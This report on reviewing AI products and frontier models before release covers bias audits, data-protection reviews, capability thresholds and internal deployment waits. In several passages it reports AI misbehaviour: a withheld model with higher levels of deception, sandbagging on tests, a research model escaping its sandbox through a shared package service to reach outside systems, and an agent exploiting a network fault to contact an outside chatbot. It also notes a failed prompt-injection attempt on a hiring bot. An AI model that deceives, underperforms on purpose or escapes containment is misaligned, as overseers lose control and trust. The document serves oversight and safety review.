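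It is less clear who made the decision. Gangwar reports that OpenAI's researchers raised concerns during internal testing and cites Jain for the reasons, but names nobody else. Jain may have made the decision or may have been explaining one made by a formal approval body, which some frontier developers have for such decisions. Reports also differ on what was decided. NPR says OpenAI was "delaying" the model, Ray says it declined to release it, and Gangwar says the launch was cancelled but OpenAI could still release the model later.

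Outsiders can verify some of the surrounding facts. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) includes tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and avoids deceiving users, along with outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. One test measured how often a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reported a rate of 0% for GPT-6 Astra and 48% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. GPT-6 Astra's successor failed on the same kind of behaviour that same month, which is a good reason to treat a new model version as a material change even when the previous version had a perfect test result.

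OpenAI later released another model, which it presents in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, has a section on a form of deception. Readers can compare what OpenAI published about the models before and after GPT-6.1 Astra.

The refusal itself is much harder to check. In the quoted remarks, Jain says that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" but doesn't say where the bar was, how far the model fell short, or whether anyone had set the bar before the tests. "Higher levels of deception", the phrase Gangwar quotes, could mean that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor or that it exceeded a fixed ceiling. Only a fixed ceiling would stop models from getting slightly worse with each release.

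Outsiders also cannot rule out other motives. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure to show restraint. But withholding a flagship model a few weeks before its release is expensive, and OpenAI admitted faults it could have kept quiet about, so its explanation is probably at least largely true.

If OpenAI had decided to launch after seeing the same results, Britain could have done little to stop it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of powers to restrict or halt a deployment among the ten gaps it identifies. It also says the AI Security Institute depends on voluntary cooperation, which doesn't guarantee access to a model before release or any action when the institute's assessment differs from the company's.

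## How the answers differ between kinds of AI product

The shop's assistant is an agent that can spend money, and most of its review has been about that power. Reviewers ask the same five questions about other products, but the answers differ. In the table, the answer that usually takes up most of the review is in bold.

| Product | Worst plausible output | Where data goes | Who can influence it | When a part fails | Prevent, detect or accept |
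|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | **Advice that harms someone who follows it** | To the developer, and sometimes into training | Users and authors of web pages | It can stop and refer people elsewhere | Prevent dangerous answers, accept clumsy ones |
| Company assistant | A salary list shown to the wrong colleague | **From every folder it can search into any answer** | Anyone who can email or share a file | Staff search by hand | Prevent, through access rights |
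| Agent with tools | An action that nobody can undo | To every service it connects to | Anyone whose text it reads | It may leave a task half done | **Prevent irreversible actions in code** |
| Scoring system | **More wrongful decisions about one group than another** | Into a person's file, perhaps for years | Whoever made the past decisions it learned from | Staff decide, with their own biases | Detect, by comparing groups |
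| Recommender | A slow shift in what someone sees | Into a profile of each user's habits | **The user's own clicks, and anyone who can fake clicks** | It can show everyone the same list | Detect, over months |
| Vehicle or medical device | Injury or death | From sensors to the manufacturer | Anyone who can alter what the sensors pick up | **It often has to keep acting** | Prevent, with evidence before launch |

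### Chatbots, company assistants and agents

A public chatbot's answer can be accurate and still hurt the person who asked. Microsoft considered this before it released Copilot Health, a section of its chatbot that can draw on users' health records and wearable data. A user who asks about calf pain may not mention a recent long-haul flight, which makes a blood clot more likely. Advice about strained muscles would suit most people who ask that question but could be fatal for someone with a clot. The team designed the system to ask follow-up questions, and more than 250 clinicians and members of the public judged the product. In May 2026 Microsoft opened it to selected adults in the United States. Microsoft's account doesn't include how often the system fails to ask a question that matters. People ask Microsoft's consumer products over 50 million health questions a day, so if Copilot Health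 handled them all, one such failure per 100,000 questions would mean more than 500 a day.

A company assistant serves far fewer people, and the main question is what it can find for them. IBD's *Notitie DPIA MS Copilot* (2025), guidance from the security service for Dutch municipalities, warns that Microsoft 365 Copilot can reach files that an organisation has failed to restrict. The supplier can't fix this, because only the municipality knows which folders should be private.

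Tests have to cover every place where staff store information. According to Office365ITPros, the bug that let Copilot Chat summarise confidential emails affected only the Sent Items and Drafts folders. A tester who tried only an email labelled confidential in the inbox would have concluded that the policy protecting such emails worked. In a statement published by WFMD, Microsoft said the user had written the emails, so this was less serious than a leak between colleagues. But the customer had set the software not to process those emails at all.

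The company also needs a record of what the assistant has opened. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to read files without leaving an entry in the audit log that customers rely on. Microsoft searched more than 90 million records in a separate log and found no evidence of harm to customers, but a customer with only the standard log would have had no record of those reads to search.

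The worst thing an agent can produce is a harmful action, and text from a stranger can trigger one, so reviewers spend most of their time deciding which actions to make impossible. Asking the user for approval doesn't cover every action. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, for example, skips the approval step if the user's first instruction already gave permission. A manager who tells it to "answer every supplier by tonight" has arguably approved a dozen emails before Cowork has written them. Reviewers could require that advance permission cover only named recipients, or only colleagues.

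### A scoring system in Amsterdam

A system that scores people can do serious harm that isn't visible in any single output. If it wrongly flags a welfare applicant, a reviewer reading the file sees an ordinary mistake. To learn whether it wrongly flags women or foreigners more often, someone has to count errors across hundreds of files.

Amsterdam tried to do this properly. Its Smart Check model gave each welfare application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, which did not include gender, age or nationality. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the model using error counts that the city supplied. For the first version, they were:

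| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants do worse on the fourth. Adjusting this model could not have equalised all four. Let p be the share of a group whose applications really need investigating, and s the share of the whole group that the model wrongly flags. Among people with nothing to investigate, the rate of wrongful flags is

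s / (1 − p)

The table implies that about 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of the others had something to investigate (p). If the city had wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group (s), Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate would have had a 28% chance of a wrongful flag, and non-Dutch applicants 37%. The values of p are uncertain because they come from past investigations, and the city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation.

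A perfect model would wrongly flag nobody, which would close the last three gaps and narrow the first from 18 percentage points to 13. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in saying that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. But the city didn't have a perfect model, so it had to choose which measures to prioritize.

The city chose to equalise the rates at which the model wrongly flagged people in different groups, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. In a trial on past applications, the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city then reweighted the past cases used in training. Among cases that had needed investigating, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and it did the reverse among the other cases. These changes nearly eliminated the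 gap.

In a live pilot from June to August 2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that it also flagged more people than the city intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding the right ones. The city stopped the pilot that November, after spending roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. But Openresearch Amsterdam, a city website, says the pilot did well on its chosen metrics, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

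The reversal may have been partly chance. The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. If half came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, that would be 80 men and 98 women. A model that was equally likely to wrongly flag men and women would produce a gap that large about one time in six. To detect such a gap reliably, the city would have needed about 3,200 applicants of each sex, four times as many as it had. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months, which would have supplied roughly that number. But during that time, investigators would have examined more applicants who had done nothing wrong.

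Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and a municipal privacy commission had all approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee that includes benefit recipients, had won some changes to the model but told the city in March 2022 to abandon the project. It argued that the scheme was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. This objection didn't depend on the results of the bias tests, so it held up better than the approvals.

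Stopping also had a downside, because it returned the work to caseworkers. The city had measured their errors and found that they too wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Any review of a scoring system should include this comparison with the existing process, and should decide beforehand which groups to check. Amsterdam never checked parents, and Lighthouse Reports found that correcting the model for nationality had made it worse for parents.

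### Recommenders, vehicles and medical devices

A recommender chooses which videos, products or posts to show people next, and its harm builds up. Take a teenager whose feed contains 5% dieting videos. If the teenager's clicks lead the system to raise that share by a tenth each week, after 20 weeks it is

5% × 1.1^20 ≈ 34%

A reviewer who looked at any one recommendation, or any one week, would see nothing alarming. Small shifts add up, as they did with the shop's ten small changes, but here nothing triggers a review because nobody has edited anything.

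Chatbots can develop a similar loop, as GPT-4o probably did when OpenAI trained it partly on users' thumbs-up ratings. Microsoft now has a Sensitive Interactions Policy for AI products that remember users and adapt to them across sessions, because users may become emotionally entangled with these products. The policy requires techniques to prevent human-like behaviour, and stronger safeguards for young people. To test for harm that builds up slowly, reviewers need simulated users who return every day for months, or a group of real users who get an unpersonalised version for comparison. The comparison can begin only after launch, so the review should set a date for checking the results.

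Most AI products can stop answering when something goes wrong, but a self-driving car on a motorway can't just switch off. Even stopping has consequences, as Waymo's stalled robotaxis showed in San Francisco. The National Academies describe an ideal system that detects when it is outside the conditions it was designed for, such as motorways by day in good weather, and refuses to operate. Even with perfect detection, refusing would work only before the journey starts. If the car meets fog halfway, it has to do something safe in conditions it wasn't designed for, and reviewers should ask what it will do.

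Software that reads medical scans has time to leave a difficult one for a radiologist, provided it can detect the difficulty. The National Academies warn that imaging systems trained at a university hospital often have problems at hospitals with a different mix of patients, such as military veterans. A hypothetical system might misread 2% of common cases and 20% of rare ones. If rare cases make up 5% of scans at the university hospital and 40% at the veterans' hospital, the same model's overall error rate is 2.9% at the first and 9.2% at the second, so the second hospital can't rely on the first one's review.

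### Microsoft's standard and its extra reviews

Microsoft has rebuilt its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules for its AI products, to allow for differences like these. As Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) explains, the requirements depend on the layer of technology and on whether Microsoft is developing or deploying it. There are three layers:

- models, such as the image generator MAI-Image-2
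- platform services, such as Foundry Agent Service, which customers use to build agents
- applications, such as Copilot Health

Core requirements apply to everything in a layer. Scenario requirements are added for particular cases, including agents, the most capable models and emotionally sensitive conversations. Microsoft doesn't give agents a separate layer, because a model, a platform service or an application can have the ability to act.

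Microsoft describes checks on its image generators at all three layers. For the models, the developers filtered violent and abusive pictures out of the training data and then tested the results. They noticed that a request for "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children, even though the request didn't mention them. They made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures. On the platform, they added stricter filters for images involving children because customers would build their own products on the model. The application, Bing Image Creator, also automatically checks each finished picture.

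For MAI-Image-2, reviewers checked more than 2,000 images by hand and found "only a very small number" that were potentially harmful. Microsoft doesn't give the number. Even if they had found none in 2,000, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15% by the 3/n rule, or 1,500 images per million.

Some products also go through a Sensitive Use review, which covers uses that could affect someone's life opportunities, safety or human rights. Examples include systems that decide who gets healthcare first and cameras in public places that could restrict the right to assemble.

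In Microsoft's wider reviews of generative AI, staff answer a short set of factual questions, and software selects the requirements that apply. This design is sensible because a product manager who wants to launch can more easily justify a wrong answer to "Is this high-risk?" than to "Does it send emails?" Microsoft has also added quality checks on the answers.

More than 30% of the roughly 450 sensitive uses that Microsoft reviewed in the year to June 2026 involved agents or similar autonomy. Nearly 30% were custom systems for individual customers, and about a fifth of those were in healthcare and life sciences. That year's reviews made up almost a quarter of the more than 1,900 cases the programme has handled since 2019. Microsoft doesn't say how many it refused or delayed. Its published case studies don't include a recommender or a vehicle, so it's unclear how well the layers suit products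 that don't generate text or pictures.

Two of Microsoft's own deployments show that a review's concerns depend on how a product is used as well as on its layer. In the human resources department, Copilot drafts answers to employees' questions about benefits and an adviser finalises each one, so the main concern is access to sensitive records. The "Ask Microsoft" agent on the company's website answers customers directly, so the concern is a wrong answer. Its team links replies to their sources, releases changes in stages, and halts deployment if automated test results fall below a set standard.

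### What the supplier and the deployer each leave to the other

The deployer, the organisation that puts a product to use, often isn't the one that built it, so the deployer and the builder can each reasonably believe that the other has checked something.

| What needs checking | Why the supplier may skip it | Why the deployer may skip it |
|---|---|---|
| Old logins to the supplier's system | Nobody remembers them | It can't see the supplier's accounts |
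| Access rights on documents | The folders belong to the customer | The files were open for years without trouble |
| Error rates for each group | It has no data on the deployer's applicants | The brochure mentions a bias test |
| Whether staff check the answers | The terms of use tell them to | The product came with safety filters |

Dutch public bodies have examined one such product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, more closely than most customers could. VO Council's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024) reports that in December 2024 SURF, the IT cooperative for Dutch education and research, advised schools not to use it for the time being, after a data protection impact assessment found four high risks. According to PONT Data&Privacy's *Privacy risicos voor Microsoft Copilot in kaart*, Microsoft's agreement with the Dutch government allowed it to handle personal data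 only as a processor, but the assessors found that it also processed data outside its customers' instructions. A deployer that based its data flow diagram on the contract would have missed this processing.

Microsoft made changes, and by September 2025 the assessors counted two medium risks and nine low ones. But Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) says the low risks are low only if each organisation takes the recommended measures, such as blocking access to Bing, writing a clear policy and monitoring the quality of the work. De Ranitz, who leads Microsoft's public sector business in the Netherlands, writes in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* that a reassessment in May 2026 left the advice unchanged. De Ranitz presents this as good news for customers, but also says that organisations must make sure their users understand what kind of tool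 Copilot is.

Suppliers' templates help only if the deployer changes them. Microsoft's *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025) tells customers to adapt the text to their own settings and use. NHS England's *Microsoft 365 Copilot template DPIA* suggests that a health organisation may need separate assessments for different uses of the same product.

Microsoft also deploys other companies' AI applications, and its Standard now includes a chapter on doing so. Teams must read the developer's documentation, assess the risks of their own use, and record any residual risk with the reason for going ahead. However, Microsoft's published examples all concern its own products, where the supplier and the deployer work for the same company and can ask each other questions.

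A smaller deployer that asks its supplier about remaining risks should also request dated evidence that names the version tested. The deployer adds any questions the supplier doesn't answer to its own list.

### When the institution isn't ready

A system can pass its tests and still have nobody to act on its results. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two projects in a large public education system. The first estimates young pupils' body measurements from ordinary photographs, so that schools can refer children who may need help. After visiting one school, the team had data and an early model within two months. Getting approval and access at more schools took over six months longer, and the school calendar limited when the team could collect data. About a dozen schools have used the system. Wider use depends on more representative data, a legal basis for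 sharing health-related information between offices, and qualified people to refer children to.

The people who examine the cases a system flags can be the tightest limit. If 12 schools each screen 300 pupils and the system flags 10%, there are 360 children to examine. One nurse who can see ten a week would take 36 weeks, nearly a school year, to reach the last child. A better model would shorten the queue only by removing children flagged wrongly, so the district needs another nurse to see the rest sooner.

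The second project analyses recordings of children reading aloud for early signs of learning problems. Before wider use, internal reviewers asked for a comparison with existing screening, limits on who could see the risk scores and how long anyone keeps the data, protocols against stigmatising labels, referral routes, consent, and a plan for changes of leadership. Only the comparison is mainly about the model. A teacher who sees "high risk" next to a six-year-old's name may expect less of that child for years, even if the score was right at the time.

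Legara and colleagues group such conditions under five headings: approvals and working practices, data, human oversight, funding after the pilot, and law. Their assessment has four possible results: not ready, internal validation, limited pilot and broader deployment. A shortage of trained operators might limit a system to a pilot, while doubts about whether schools may legally share the data could stop it altogether. They also propose a matching assessment of whether the supplier can maintain the system, support audits and respond to incidents.

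The three researchers acknowledge that their evidence is thin. They all work for the Philippine education department's AI research centre, and they have two cases from one school system. Both projects slowed down because some of the five conditions were missing. Neither went ahead without them and failed, so the cases show that institutional gaps delay launches, not that the delays prevented harm. The researchers also claim that each condition is necessary but decline to say whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another, which it can't if each is necessary.

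### A hiring chatbot that fits four rows

Many products fit more than one row of the table. For example, a chatbot might question job applicants, search the company's records about them, and book interviews with managers. It is a public chatbot, a company assistant and an agent. It is also a scoring system, even if it never displays a score, because it selects which applicants get an interview.

Computing's *McDonald’s AI hiring bot exposed 64 million applicants’ details* reports that more than 90% of McDonald's franchisees recruit through a website where a chatbot called Olivia, built by the supplier Paradox.ai, collects applicants' details and gives them personality tests. In 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry tried to attack the chatbot with prompt injection and failed, according to HotHardware's *Super-Size Security Fail*. They then noticed a login link for Paradox.ai's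 staff and got in with "123456" as the username and password. This exposed 64 million records, including names, email addresses and phone numbers, as Krebs on Security (2025) reports. Claremont Graduate University (2025) adds that the login belonged to a test account abandoned since 2019.

A review that treated Olivia only as a chatbot would have tested its replies, found them fairly robust, and missed the login. Reviewers would have been more likely to find it through the data question, if they had asked who could open the applicants' records and insisted on a complete list, which the franchisees couldn't have made themselves.

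Computing also mentions that Olivia trapped some candidates in a loop. In an ordinary chatbot that would be an annoyance, but in hiring it amounts to a rejection that nobody decided on or recorded. Suppose 1,000 native speakers and 1,000 other people start the conversation, and 900 of the native speakers finish it but only 600 of the others do. If the bot books interviews for 40% of those who finish in each group, 360 native speakers get interviews and 240 of the others do. A comparison of completed applications would show no difference, because the interview rate is the same in both groups. Reviewers would find the gap only by combining a chatbot question (who gives up?) with a scoring question (who gets the interview?).

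A product can also move into a new row after launch, as when a manager asks a company assistant which employee is the weakest. Microsoft has tried to prevent this. Copilot Cowork refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance, and de Ranitz describes a "Workplace Harm" filter that keeps Copilot from judging employees from workplace messages. The filter can also remove things it shouldn't, and Privacy Company kept two risks at medium partly because there was no way to adjust or disable the filtering.

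A product can match more than one row of the table, so reviewers should go through every row that describes something the product can do and use the strictest answer in each column. For the hiring chatbot, a reasonable first launch would leave the record search off and let the bot offer an interview to everyone who meets written minimum requirements. The company would count the applicants who start the conversation as well as those who finish it, and would get the supplier's list of accounts before any applicant enters their name.

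## Reviewing the most capable models before staff use and before release

Unlike a hiring chatbot, a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) has too many intended uses for its developer to assess each one separately, as Khlaaf advises. One customer will use it to answer emails about broken products, and another will have it search a power company's software for flaws. Frontier developers therefore look for the most dangerous thing the model could do for a determined user, and ask whether the safeguards are strong enough for a model with that ability.

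### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two levels. At "High", a model makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by giving someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. At "Critical", it creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

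The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or seriously injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. GPT-4o's flattery fell far below that threshold, so this process can only supplement an ordinary launch review.

Thresholds are useful because a developer can measure an ability before anyone has thought of all its uses. But OpenAI tracks only dangers it can measure, so a danger that nobody knows how to test for gets no threshold. Sandbagging is when a model does worse on a test than it would in real use. OpenAI lists it as a subject for further research, even though a model that sandbagged would make the results for every threshold unreliable. For now, OpenAI's approach is to find test methods that overcome sandbagging or to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

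### OpenAI's process, step by step

1. **Is the model covered?** The process applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and to any agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only staff will use it. It also applies to an existing model when a change, such as letting customers fine-tune it, makes the earlier reports no longer fit.
2. **Capabilities Report.** Testers try to get the most out of the model. They use a version that almost never refuses, with the highest settings and the best available tools. Automated tests have pass marks that OpenAI fixed beforehand.
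3. **First decision.** The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reads the report. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial.
4. **Safeguards Report.** If the model has crossed a threshold, staff list the ways severe harm could happen, match each with safeguards, and give evidence that these work. They also estimate the residual risk.
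5. **Second decision.** The group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards too weak and suggest other conditions.
6. **Final decision.** OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

Setting the pass marks in advance is good practice, because nobody can move them after seeing a disappointing result. But the group also uses "holistic judgment", so a score above the mark doesn't automatically mean the model has crossed the threshold. The group only advises, and the people who make the final decision are responsible for OpenAI's revenue as well as its safety.

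Under the 2025 text, OpenAI would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned training run of one type and was rewriting its safety rules. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was the first to reach the Critical level and described stronger safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that same month.

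OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, so the revision was no surprise. But a company that revises its rules while an important product awaits approval has a strong reason to choose rules the product can meet, so outsiders would have more confidence in a standard written a year earlier.

### Other developers' versions

The large developers have borrowed from each other. OpenAI acknowledges that its two reports parallel those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and that Meta's framework influenced OpenAI's criteria for choosing which dangers to track. Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision, so people who run the business decided at Anthropic too. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 to rely more on regular published risk reports.

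Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 revision of its framework, it committed to reviewing a safety case before the public launch of a model that had reached one, and before large-scale internal use of models that had reached the levels for AI research. In its February 2025 framework, Amazon set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and promised not to deploy a model that exceeded one unless appropriate safeguards were in place. For a reviewer, the most important difference between such promises is whether they cover use by the company's own staff.

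### Why deployment begins inside the company

Staff at these companies use new models well before the public does. Between late February and late September 2026, the models available to most Anthropic employees scored an average of about 5 points higher on a capability index than those available to customers, according to Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public*.

A model used by staff can also do a different kind of damage. A customer's agent that goes wrong can delete the customer's files, while a developer's own agent that goes wrong can alter the software that trains and monitors the next model. OpenAI's framework partly accounts for this. A model rated High in biology needs safeguards against misuse before outside release, but one rated High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large numbers of staff use it. OpenAI reasons that a model able to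 get around monitoring could weaken OpenAI's control over every other risk.

An incident in July 2026 shows why even staff use is too late for the first review. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, an OpenAI research model escaped its isolated environment during a test of its hacking ability and got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents in the test were supposed to be separate from each other, but all could write to an internal service for fetching software packages. They used it to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. A data flow diagram that included the package service would have shown that every agent could both read from it and write to it.

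OpenAI never planned to release this model, so a review before release would never have looked at it.

### Three stages and a 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The details summarised here come from 日本時事新聞. In the table, "alignment" means training a model to behave as its developer intends.

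| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards | What OpenAI tests before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | A sealed environment without internet access | Isolation and monitoring | Whether the model evades restrictions, how easy it is to monitor, and how it behaves in replayed coding sessions |
| Staff use | The internet, Slack, source code and internal systems | Alignment, filters and monitoring | A wider range of behaviour, resistance to automated attacks, and any alarms from staff use |
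| Public release | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, filters and later investigation of suspicious accounts | No next stage |

The safeguards change because the model's access changes. OpenAI says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so during research it relies mainly on isolation. An isolated model can't do much useful work for employees, so at the second stage OpenAI gives up most of the isolation and has to rely more on alignment. The review before staff use is therefore probably the most important. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the company had paused staff access to a model after it behaved in ways that earlier tests had missed.

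OpenAI says it may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decision at each stage, but 日本時事新聞 doesn't describe this check as a requirement.

OpenAI has also built a central system, described in *Control Room*, that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The system works on the servers that run the model, so researchers don't have to remember to write their own stop buttons. The delay occurs because the servers store their permission to run for a short time before checking it again. If Control Room breaks down, the models stop.

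The 35 seconds begin only when a person or program decides to stop the model. On 20 September 2026, before OpenAI described this system publicly, an agent in training found a fault in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. A faster switch would have saved very little of that time. OpenAI now stops the job automatically when the monitor detects internet access, which should help much more.

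Speed matters because OpenAI sometimes runs large groups of agents, such as the 10,000 that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. If each agent in such a group took one action every ten seconds, the group would take 35,000 actions in 35 seconds and 9 million in two and a half hours.

### Safety cases before training

Some reviews may soon begin earlier, during training. On 28 September 2026, the day it confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published guidelines for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from scores. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It concedes that a safety case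 for AI can't easily be as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour appears at each level of ability.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tie a safety case to a particular context. A general-purpose model has no single context after release, but a training run does, because it happens on known computers with known tools and network connections. Reviewers can therefore check an argument such as "even if the model tries to reach the internet, it will have to get through three separate barriers".

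A safety case for training has to cover a model that doesn't exist yet. Barriers that contained the last model may fail to contain the next one, as happened in July. The safety case should therefore state how capable the model may become before the case expires. If the model passes that level partway through the run, the developer should stop and test the barriers again with the stronger model. OpenAI already has its strongest models try to break out of its research environment, which provides the right kind of evidence.

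### A fixed wait before staff use

All of these reviews depend on somebody judging whether the evidence is good enough. A fixed waiting period is attractive because it doesn't require that judgement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, includes a waiting period among five principles for new laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), to prevent AI from improving itself without human understanding. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposal, under which companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day version that restricts capabilities research, meaning work on making models more capable, but not all staff use of a model.

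annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a stricter rule that would cover all internal use except safety testing:

- The developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact model. If the developer later changes the model, the fingerprint no longer matches.
- Staff can't use that version for a minimum number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90.
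- The developer may keep training the model in the meantime. If training had to stop, developers would submit fewer versions for testing, and unused research ideas would pile up and lead to a bigger jump later.
- In an emergency, the auditor can release one named version early to deal with a specific incident, such as another model that is already causing damage.

The best argument for a waiting period is that it removes a reason to rush. If a team can't use the model until day 60, finishing the safety tests on day 20 doesn't let it start any sooner.

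It is less obvious that testers need the calendar time. Suppose they run 1,000 realistic sessions a day and see no serious failures. After 14 days, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 1 failure in 4,700 sessions. If staff then run 100,000 sessions a day, there could still be up to 21 serious failures a day. Testing for 60 days at the same rate would reduce that to 5, but so would running 4,300 sessions a day for 14 days. Running more sessions a day can therefore replace a longer wait for short tasks, but not for long ones, because no number of testers can find out in 14 days what a model does in the third week of a project. annawang expects the waiting period to grow for this reason, as models work for longer, remember more and operate in groups.

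The main objection is that waits wouldn't slow AI development by much. The estimates below of the extra time before each milestone are all very uncertain.

| Wait | AI matches the best human AI researchers (Lifland) | AI can do nearly all office work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60–90 for Lifland) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

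Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei has argued for slowing down enough to gain an extra year or two. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, gaining a year would require a wait of about 174 days. The wait would probably need to be longer, because in these results the delay gained per day of waiting falls from 2.6 days for a 14-day wait to 2.1 for a 60-day wait. Both sets of estimates come from models built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

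This objection is strong if the wait is meant to slow progress toward superintelligence, but weaker if it is meant to give reviewers time. A reviewer who finds a dangerous fault on the tenth day has prevented harm even if the wait didn't delay superintelligence at all. People who want to slow progress may prefer a limit on the share of computing power that companies use for capabilities research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate such limits as about as good as waits or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

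A waiting period also doesn't ensure that anyone tests the model. A company could leave it untouched for two weeks and then give it to staff with no new evidence. A rule should therefore require both a minimum period and a completed review.

Companies might also avoid the wait by making each model only slightly better than the last, like the shop's ten small changes. annawang's rule deals with this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so a series of small improvements would eventually trigger the rule. Somebody still has to decide what "substantially more capable" means.

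Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that a company could use a model to build its successor only after the public had had access to that model for at least 90 days. Brinton similarly argues that developers should use only publicly released models for their own research. Millions of users would find faults that a few hundred testers would miss, and outsiders would know how capable the models were.

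But this would expose the public to a model before the developer had finished studying it, and the danger is greatest for the models that most need to be studied first. Releasing a model to everyone for 90 days is a bad way to test its safety if it can break into well-protected systems. OpenAI offers some of its strongest cybersecurity and biology tools only to vetted users. Anyone writing a rule like Patel's would have to decide whether that counts as public release. Counting it would mean the public learns less, while excluding it would give companies a reason to release dangerous tools more widely.

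### Open-weight release

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the extreme case for reviewers because most safeguards stop working once the models are released.

| Safeguard | Model on the developer's servers | Model that anyone can download |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Attackers have to trick the model | Attackers can retrain it |
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer runs them | Each user can leave them out |
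| Monitoring | The developer can find and ban suspicious accounts | The developer sees nothing |
| Rollback | Took about a day for GPT-4o | Copies remain in use |

Detection loses most of its value here because the developer can't switch the model off, even if outsiders notice an attack that used it. The developer can only prevent the harm before release or accept it.

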